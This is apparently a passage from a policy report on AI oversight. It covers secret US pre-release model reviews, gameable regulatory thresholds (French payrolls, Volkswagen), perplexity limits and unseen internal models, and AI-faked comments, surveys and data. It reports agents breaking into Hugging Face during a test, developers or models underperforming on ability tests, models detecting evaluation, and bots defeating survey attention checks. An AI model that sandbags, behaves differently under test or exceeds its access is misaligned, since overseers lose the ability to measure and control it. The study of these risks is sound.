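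Meanwhile the government used other means to control releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against the AI company Anthropic, which had to suspend two of its models worldwide within 90 minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted.

The White House said it had finished the AI framework by the 1 August deadline but would not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

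Much of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at White House meetings on 4 August. They told Axios, in *Inside Trump's AI framework*, that the framework covers only models that are closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. During the review, the models would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used them.

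The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. One practical reason is that a government can't control who uses a model that is already on thousands of computers. There are also commercial interests. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* notes that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia attended the meetings, and that its chief executive, who supports open models, had met Trump the week before. This doesn't show that Nvidia influenced the rule, but if the White House had published the rule with its reasons, outsiders could at least have judged them.

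### The records lawsuit

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, a list of its participants and its legal basis. It requested the same for GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse through which AI companies and others share information about software flaws. One of the four agencies, the Office of the National Cyber Director, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

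That excuse may well have been true. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) shows a backlog of 144 requests in a quarter when it processed 110. The federal government as a whole received a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, and its backlog also reached a record, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Even an unintended delay can keep information from the public as effectively as a refusal.

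Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the unclassified procedures, but not the secret tests or thresholds. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress can't oversee programs whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies left out of them can't find out why. The group wanted the records by 30 September, when a legal protection for companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE was due to expire. New models were going through the review in the meantime.

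The first release came within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages almost entirely blacked out except for the names of two officials who took part in the discussion. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that the government had to supply, which describes each record without revealing its contents:

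| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal advice |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal and legal advice |
| 28 messages naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, business secrets |

Even this index shows that the government had approved partners by 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework. It had drawn the list of partners from the developers' confidential customer lists, so the companies probably had considerable influence over who got early access. The only record it identified on legal authority was a draft written before the president signed the order. A better legal analysis may exist, but it isn't among the 30 records.

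The national security claim is harder to reconcile with what the White House official told Axios in August, because that exemption covers only properly classified information and the official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, or the seven pages may mention secret thresholds. Officials could also have classified the document later, since American rules let an agency classify a record after someone requests it if a senior official is personally involved. A court can ask which of these happened. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

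### Would publishing the tests help attackers?

Publishing some secret information about AI models would help attackers and spies. If a government report showed that a certain model could break into the control systems of water plants, attackers would know which model to steal or misuse, and the plants might need months to fix the flaw. Spies who saw a list of trusted partners would know where to look for a powerful model that is not yet on sale.

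A secret threshold might also make the review harder to game. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* notes that developers can design models to stay just under a limit on computing power. They could do the same with a published test score. But the order lets agencies share their assessments with AI developers, who have the most to gain from staying under the threshold. If developers learn the threshold, they could still game the review, even though the threshold stays hidden from attackers and the public.

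CAISI's report on Kimi K3 weakens the case for publishing nothing. It included scores on a test of how well models turn a known software flaw into a working attack, so the government thought it could safely publish at least some results of this kind. Kimi K3 may be a special case because it is Chinese, and publicising a rival's abilities and weaknesses can serve American interests. But the danger a report poses to a water plant depends on what it reveals, whatever the developer's nationality.

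Senator Budd, a Republican who supports the administration's security aims, wrote to the administration in June asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's earlier reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepts that the NSA should have a role and that some threats are real. So the disagreement is partly over how much to redact, which is easier to settle than whether to have secrets at all.

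Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secret criteria known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group adds that this administration has retaliated against AI companies before. These concerns are a reason to want an independent check on the review, but neither the lawsuit nor the reporting has shown that anyone used it to reward a friend or punish a critic.

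The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. An analysis published by Just Security argues that the government could not lawfully require permits under this order, which cites no statute allowing them, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. They could both be right, because a developer that had watched Anthropic lose access to two models in 90 minutes might volunteer without receiving an order it could challenge in court.

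Secrecy about AI testing predates this order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. Those agreements let the government examine new models. The new framework also gives it a say in who receives them first, which strengthens the case for openness.

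### Which facts could the government publish?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists basic facts that were still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Some of the missing facts would help an attacker much more than others:

| Fact | What outsiders could judge from it | Danger in publishing it |
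|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Whether Congress ever granted this power | Hard to see any |
| Participating developers | Whether competitors get the same treatment | Low, since several are already known |
| Number of models reviewed, delayed or refused | Whether the review is voluntary in practice | Low, if published after a few months |
| Trusted partners | Whether access goes to political friends | Real, for partners who might become targets |
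| Threshold for a covered model | Whether developers are slipping under it | Moderate |
| Test questions and flaws discovered | Whether the tests are any good | High |

Publishing the first three rows would show the most about how much power the government has gained, with little risk. The case for disclosing the trusted partners is less clear, but the government could publish the criteria for choosing them, or how many come from each industry, without naming anyone.

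A count of AI reviews would need some detail to be useful. The surveillance figures were misleading because one application could cover millions of people. Similarly, one AI review could involve a brief conversation or delay a product with a billion users by a month. The government should therefore report how long each review lasted and whether the developer changed its plans afterwards.

The earlier test of legitimate secrecy still applies to the facts that have to stay secret. A published order covers the secret test questions, although the president wrote that order alone. A new government would probably have the same reason to hide the questions. The framework's legal basis fails the secrecy test because no future government would need to hide which law it was using.

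Any outside check on the secret parts depends on Congress and the courts. A congressional committee could ask to read the framework with its own lawyers and technical staff present, help that Rockefeller lacked in 2003. The judge in the records case can read the seven pages in private and decide whether every sentence needs to be secret.

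## How do companies fall outside the rules that require them to report?

Companies fall outside reporting rules by staying below the threshold at which a rule applies, by hiding that they have crossed it, or by doing nothing while technology makes it obsolete. One example of an obsolete threshold is in California's AI law, which applies only to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than that.

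A missing report looks the same in all three cases, so an outsider needs other evidence to tell them apart. The best evidence on how companies behave near a legal threshold comes from French employment law.

### What happens at 50 employees

For many years, a French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found in tax records from 1995 to 2007 that far fewer manufacturers had 50 employees than 49. Among firms with exactly 49 employees, 12 percent were the same size a year later, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and 2 percent of firms with 52.

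Garicano and his co-authors concluded that many firms were choosing to stay small. They estimated that the rules cost larger firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour, and cost France about 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Staff at firms just below the threshold also worked longer, about 1,710 hours a year instead of the expected 1,650, as if their employers were avoiding new hires. The researchers doubted that firms were simply lying about their size, because workers have contracts and pension rights, and France employed 2,190 inspectors, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more staff.

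But employers fill in the number of employees on their tax returns themselves. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the number from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify because each entry concerns a named worker and errors bring heavy fines. The spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50 to 70 percent at the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, a pattern that careless counting would not produce.

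Companies could understate their headcount in tax returns with little risk, because the figure didn't affect their tax bill and tax inspectors had little reason to check it. The law used a different headcount, which nobody could calculate without full access to the employment contracts, so unions and workers relied on the declared figure. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent once the declared headcount passed 49.

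Most of the spike seems to have come from firms reporting false headcounts, though some may still have held back on hiring, since a false headcount doesn't explain the longer hours. The full study, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), also found signs that the threshold had little effect on companies' growth. The 3.4 percent estimate is probably too high because it assumes that firms obeyed the law.

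### Avoidance, evasion and an outdated line

A company that stops hiring at 49 employees to stay below a reporting threshold of 50 is practising avoidance, which is legal. One that has 53 employees but declares 49 is practising evasion. A third company might stay below the threshold without trying to, because it has 30 employees and software that lets them do the work of 80. Its headcount is then a poor measure of how big the business is.

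| | What the company reports | What independent records show | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | A true figure just below the line | The same cluster just below the line | Bring duties in gradually |
| Evasion | A false figure below the line | No cluster, and some firms above the line | Check the figures and punish false ones |
| Outdated line | A true figure, often far below the line | Important companies well below the line | Move the line or measure something else |

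Avoiding a reporting threshold can still be gaming. A business group could split a 50-employee company into two 25-employee companies under the same owner, which would change the indicator without changing the owner's power. In France, Garicano and colleagues found that the number of companies drops at 50 employees even among independent companies, so splitting can't fully explain the drop.

### Volkswagen passes the test

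Regulators can run a test instead of relying on a company's own figures, but a company that knows the test can prepare for it. American regulators used to approve cars based largely on exhaust measurements taken in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road.

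The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed this by accident. It expected diesel cars sold in America to be clean and hoped to hold them up as an example to Europe, so it paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three of them with portable measuring equipment on board. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed the test in a Californian regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed around or below the limit, so it was possible for a diesel to do so in ordinary driving.

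The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed the results on technical problems for more than a year, and recalled cars for a software update that barely helped. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat on emissions tests.

Fraud explained only part of the gap between laboratory and road emissions. By the same research group's estimate, new European cars emitted about 9 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in official tests in 2001, and 42 percent more by 2015. Much of that growth came from carmakers using the latitude that the test rules allowed, so the figures would have been misleading even if regulators had caught every cheat. In 2017 the European Union began requiring road tests for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Carmakers find these tests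 harder to prepare for because driving conditions vary.

### Which AI developers have to report?

AI laws also use size thresholds, usually based on training compute. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, rewritten to follow California's definitions closely, takes effect in January 2027. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

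| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | More than 10<sup>25</sup> for the strictest duties |
| Revenue | Over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | Over $500 million a year | No minimum |
| Public release | Developer publishes a report on each new frontier model | Similar | Rules apply to models placed on the EU market |
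| Internal deployment | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments | Similar | Largely outside if the model serves no outside customer |
| Who falls outside | Models under the line; developers with little revenue escape most duties | Much the same | Purely internal, military and research-only models |

Legislators meant the revenue test to spare small businesses, but revenue is a poor measure of size for a company funded by investors. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, an AI company with no product, at about $32 billion in 2025. A company like that could train a model far above the compute threshold and still escape the heavier duties in both states, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

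The EU's rules have no revenue minimum, and their compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The European Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding them by using less compute. In California, a state department has to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

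European law is weaker on models that never reach customers. The preamble to the EU AI Act excludes a company's own model from the rules if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers disagree about how broad this exclusion is, particularly when a company uses one model to build another that it later sells.

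California's law covers internal deployment. Large developers have to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, normally every three months. But the public has no right to see these summaries, and a model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations doesn't count as a frontier model. The secret federal framework may cover some models that state laws don't, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

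### Why most Claude models fall below the line

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that these included some that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that Anthropic had confirmed the figure includes the later stages of training. This makes the comparison with California's threshold fair, because the law counts those stages too. Another commenter pointed out that the largest Claude models could still exceed the threshold, since McCandlish said only "most".

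This is not evidence of evasion, or even of avoidance. A company trying to stay under a threshold would tend to stop just short of it, as French firms did at 49 employees, but many of these models used considerably less than 10<sup>26</sup>. Anthropic also had an ordinary reason to limit its compute, which is expensive, and it volunteered the information. IT之家 reports that the company has since June also proposed lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup>. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks its training is more efficient.

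That last belief is flattering to Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it. AI developers usually keep their training compute secret, so there are no records like the French payroll data to compare with their claims. But if Anthropic had wanted to escape regulation, it probably wouldn't have told legislators that their threshold was too high.

The better explanation is that training compute has become a weaker proxy for capability. Suppose that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. If a model took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2024, an equally capable model in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A law written in 2024 with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would cover the first model and miss the second, although neither developer gamed anything. This is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in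 which a relationship that held when people chose the measure no longer holds. At the same rate, lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> would delay the problem by about two years.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation.

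A threshold that applies to each model separately can also fail to reflect the size of the company. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs very roughly $100 million, so one quarter's spending could have paid for about a hundred such runs. Much of the money presumably went on serving customers and on experiments. Still, a rule based on a company's total compute would cover Anthropic no matter how little compute it needed to train each model.

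### Measuring prediction instead of compute

If compute no longer tracks ability well, regulators could try to measure ability more directly. To allow this, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that developers share a measure called perplexity.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is by what actually comes next:

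perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub> )

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one-quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

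Better training methods lower perplexity even when compute stays the same, so measuring perplexity could reveal progress that a compute threshold misses. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this is a perplexity of about 2, like guessing between two equally likely options. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

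OpenAI also published its own scores for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders could not have seen that acceleration before OpenAI disclosed the figures.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but he argued against basing a limit on perplexity. He said that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, developers reward a model for doing tasks well.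 Perplexity measures a model before that stage.

OpenAI's own data support Kaplan's point about what perplexity misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later training. A perplexity limit would have treated them as about equally capable, and a developer near the limit could have kept improving its models without getting closer to it.

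*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent every time, so its preferred answer is always right, and its perplexity is 1.67. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99 percent on nine questions and 1 percent on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its perplexity is lower, at 1.60.

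Comparing companies is harder still because log-perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 100. The one that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0, while the one that divides it into 125 has a log-perplexity of 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Scoring by the character would solve this, but developers would also need to use the same test text. OpenAI took its text from its own code, which it can't share with rivals without letting them train on it.

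Gaming would be a particular problem because a company near a limit would want to score badly on a test of ability, which is much easier than scoring well. If each developer also trains the model, chooses the text and reports the result, nobody else can tell whether the score is honest, whereas Volkswagen had to cheat on emissions tests in a laboratory it didn't run.

Kaplan works for a rival, Anthropic, and may prefer a limit that suits it. But his objections don't depend on his motives, and people who welcomed the proposal raised similar ones. The objections are strongest against a fixed limit. Perplexity is useful for tracking one company's progress if the company keeps its test the same, and Pachocki had suggested combining it with other measures. He also expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. An AI model might acquire that ability without anyone intending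 it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program it into their cars.

### Models that never leave the company

A measure of a model's ability doesn't help if outsiders don't know the model exists. Customers use a released model, rivals study it and researchers publish its test scores, but outsiders have none of this evidence when a company uses a model only internally. Observers can see data centres, but they can't tell which models are running inside.

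In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix, Matteo Pistillo and their colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned that companies' internal use of AI could become a serious blind spot. A company whose best model speeds up its own research may gain more by keeping the model than by selling it. It could use each model to build a better one while the public judged its progress by older products. The report considers the dangers that the company loses control of such a system and that a few people gain enormous power before anyone outside can respond. It recommends that companies tell selected outsiders, including governments, which systems they use internally and how they control them.

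In 2025 this was largely an argument about what might happen, but later disclosures have shown the gap between internal and released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's December chart included unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased model. Developers need time to test a model before selling it, so a gap of a few months isn't suspicious in itself. But the companies chose when to reveal these models, and the scores don't show how many employees use a model or what they let it do.

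Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" (reported by Wheatley, 2026, in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 17 September). The company published figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This would be a real improvement on the company's own charts if the evaluators can publish what they find.

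METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since rivals could use details of how a company speeds up its research. The same details would also help outsiders judge how much of a lead the company had gained.

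METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the missing evidence, but they know that it is missing and roughly what it concerned.

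## What has AI changed about faking records, data and public support?

AI has made it much cheaper to fake comments, survey answers and data that seem to come from many different people. Experiments since 2019 show that language models' fakes can fool readers, legislators' offices and survey companies. But the biggest known frauds were possible without language models. In 2017 an American regulator received nearly 18 million fake comments, mostly made from templates, and there is no good evidence that AI wrote the responses that overwhelmed a British consultation on vaping in 2023.

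Public support is an indicator of concentrated power because it suggests whether a government or company is following public opinion or overriding it. Faking that support can make a decision that benefits a few people look like a response to popular demand.

### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, asked the public about repealing its net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

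| Who sent them | Fake comments | Position on repeal |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign funded by the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | For |
| One 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Against |
| Nobody knows | More than 1.6 million | Against |

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. The campaign hired marketing firms to recruit supporters, but the firms copied names and addresses they already had and claimed these people had agreed to take part. One firm used personal details stolen in a data breach. According to internal documents, the campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

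The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", although the campaign's organisers ignored warning signs and hid the industry's role. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. A company that pays for volume and doesn't check whether the support is real can therefore benefit from fake support without asking anyone to fake it.

The fakes were easy to spot because many came from templates. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*, Weiss divides one sentence from a campaign of 1.3 million comments into eight parts, each with three interchangeable phrases. That gives 6,561 versions, but anyone who lines them up can see the pattern. The email addresses were another clue. The Center for Public Integrity reported that 94 percent of the addresses in one group of 1.9 million comments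 belonged to victims of the same data breach.

However, the comments' text did not reliably show who was responsible. Weiss, writing before the attorney general's report, described the fake comments as overwhelmingly in favour of repeal. The attorney general, who had obtained internal documents, found more than 9 million fake comments against it.

The FCC voted three to two for repeal. American agencies have to consider relevant comments but don't have to follow the majority, so the fake comments may not have changed the decision, though they can still help to justify one. Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) describes fake letters supporting a merger between two banks, OneWest and CIT. The regulator knew about the letters before it approved the merger, and cited public support anyway.

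### China's handwritten propaganda

The Chinese government has used people to fake public opinion on a larger scale. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, studied emails leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. The emails contained 43,757 posts that officials wrote while posing as ordinary citizens. More than 200 government agencies supplied 99.3 percent of them. The researchers looked for signs of bots and concluded that a person had written each post.

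King and colleagues classified a random sample of 200 of the posts and found none that argued with the government's critics, though most observers had assumed that these writers did so. About 80 percent of all the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary heroes. The posts also came in bursts. After riots in the Xinjiang region in 2013, the office sent an email about them at 5:30 p.m., and by 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues think the aim was to distract people from events that might lead to protests.

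Researchers estimated that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. The estimate depends on other places resembling Zhanggong district, though the researchers found similar content in accounts elsewhere.

If each post took two minutes to write, 448 million posts would take about 15 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 7,500 full-time employees. China's government can easily afford that. AI could do the same work for much less, but the saving matters most to a company or small group that doesn't have thousands of civil servants.

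### Did AI flood Britain's vaping consultation?

In October 2023 the British government asked the public about its plans to phase out smoking and discourage children from vaping. It received 118,756 responses and discarded 90,835 (76 percent) as the work of bots, according to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). Many were duplicates sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses. Their data also didn't match the order in which a person would have seen the questions.

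Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) summarises what they learned from a freedom of information request. All but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9 percent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. None contained written comments.

| Responses counted | Result on restricting disposable vapes |
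|---|---|
| All of them | 81.3% against |
| Only those the government judged genuine | 79.6% in favour |

Maani and Gilmore could not check the government's sorting because the health department refused to release the full set of responses, on grounds of cost. It also withheld technical data about the flagged ones, citing exemptions for national security and law enforcement. The department was probably right about most of the responses it removed, since large numbers of real people are unlikely to have answered so uniformly. It's harder to know whether better-disguised bots remained among the other 27,921. It is reassuring that about three-quarters of British adults in a separate poll cited by the government supported limits on how shops promote vapes and on packaging that appeals to children.

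*The Guardian* called the episode an apparent attempt to use AI, and Bowthorpe (2026) did the same in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*. But the government's report doesn't mention AI, and *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), a press release from Gilmore's own university, Bath, calls the responses "automated". The bots left the form's 27 boxes for written comments empty, though a language model would have been most useful there. A short, ordinary program can tick the same three boxes 90,000 times. Somebody may have used AI to write that program, but nothing published so far shows it.

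The sender is also unknown. Maani and Gilmore say the pattern suggests a coordinated campaign and fits the tobacco industry's past attempts to influence consultations, but they don't accuse anyone. In the government's own figures, 64 percent of the respondents who admitted links to the tobacco industry supported restrictions on disposable vapes, which is a reason for caution. The government did not ask about links to the vaping industry. The number of responses isn't evidence of a rich sponsor either, since one teenager sent far more to the FCC.

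### Can people recognise machine-written comments?

In 2021, Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the fake net neutrality comments because they were crude, and that AI would remove this weakness. Two experiments had already tested the idea with models that are now very old.

Weiss ran the earlier one in October 2019, when the federal website Medicaid.gov was collecting comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes:

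1. He took 18,896 comments from earlier consultations on similar plans in 17 states, and used them to train the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI.
2. The model produced 179,034 new comments. He read about 2,000 and kept the 1,001 that made the most sense.
3. A program submitted them over four days at irregular intervals. The website blocked his computer after 897 comments, so the program sent the rest through other addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt.
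4. He told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

The fakes made up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments the website received. Weiss then showed a sample of real and fake comments to 108 people who had passed a short test with easier examples. They classified 49.6 percent correctly, no better than guessing.

Weiss discarded about half of the comments he read, so the model was not yet good enough to work alone. The readers were also online workers, not officials who knew the subject. Newer models write far better, so hand-picking is largely unnecessary. The block after 897 comments is more relevant today, because it shows that a website can detect mass fake comments by their source even when nobody can tell from the text that they are fake.

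For *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to roughly 7,200 American state legislators in 2020. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, wrote the others. If legislators' offices could spot the AI-written emails, they should have answered fewer of them. On three issues, reply rates did not clearly differ. On the other three, the reply rate for AI-written emails was about two percentage points lower.

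A reply shows at most that an office thought a letter was worth answering, since some offices may reply to everything. Kreps and Kriner did not measure whether any legislator voted differently.

A case in California shows how hard it can be to say what counts as fake. In 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area considered rules to reduce the use of gas heating appliances. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in early 2026 that the agency had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI tools for writing to officials. When staff contacted a small sample of the people named on the comments, at least three said they had not written to the agency. The agency's board rejected the rules seven to five.

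A resident who opposes a rule and lets AI write the letter is still expressing a real opinion, but sending a letter in the name of a resident who never agreed to it is fraud. The letters would look the same, so an agency has to contact the people named on them to tell them apart. It would need to contact far more than a handful to estimate how many letters were false.

### Survey respondents who do not exist

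An official who distrusts public comments can commission a survey, which is supposed to reach people who would never write in. But many surveys now recruit paid volunteers online, and AI can pose as these volunteers too.

For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that gave itself an age, income and education, and answered survey questions to match. It paused for as long as a person would take to read, moved the mouse and made typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of the questions that survey companies use to catch bots and careless respondents. Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a human respondent might earn $1.50 for the same work.

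The program could also follow a political instruction. In one test, 34 percent of its invented respondents approved of the president. When Westwood told it to favour one party, approval rose to 98 percent or fell to zero, depending on the party.

Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed who was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. The numbers are small because the race was close. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,500 people is 15 people, so adding 16 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Reversing a ten-point lead in the same poll would take 151 fake responses, which AI could still produce for less than $10.

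This experiment measured what such a program can do, not how many are already answering surveys. To rig a particular poll, someone would also have to get enough fake volunteers accepted by the company running it. Polls that choose people at random from a list of addresses are harder to infiltrate, because a bot can't volunteer for them. They also cost much more, so the governments and charities that most need an independent check may not be able to afford them.

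### Inventing the data behind a result

AI can now produce in minutes the thousands of fake individual records that an auditor might ask to see. A government that controls its statistical office can publish a false total without AI, but inventing the records behind it by hand takes more work.

In 2023, three Italian eye specialists, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare, showed in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that AI can fabricate clinical trial data. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to invent a trial comparing two operations for a disease of the cornea, and told it which operation should have better results. It produced records for 300 eyes that supported this false conclusion, although real trials had found that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years.

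The journal *Nature* asked two specialists in detecting fraudulent research to examine the data. They found several signs that it was invented:

- Many patients' recorded sex didn't match what their names would suggest.
- Eye measurements taken before and after surgery had no relationship to each other, although a patient whose sight is worse than average beforehand will often still have below-average sight afterwards.
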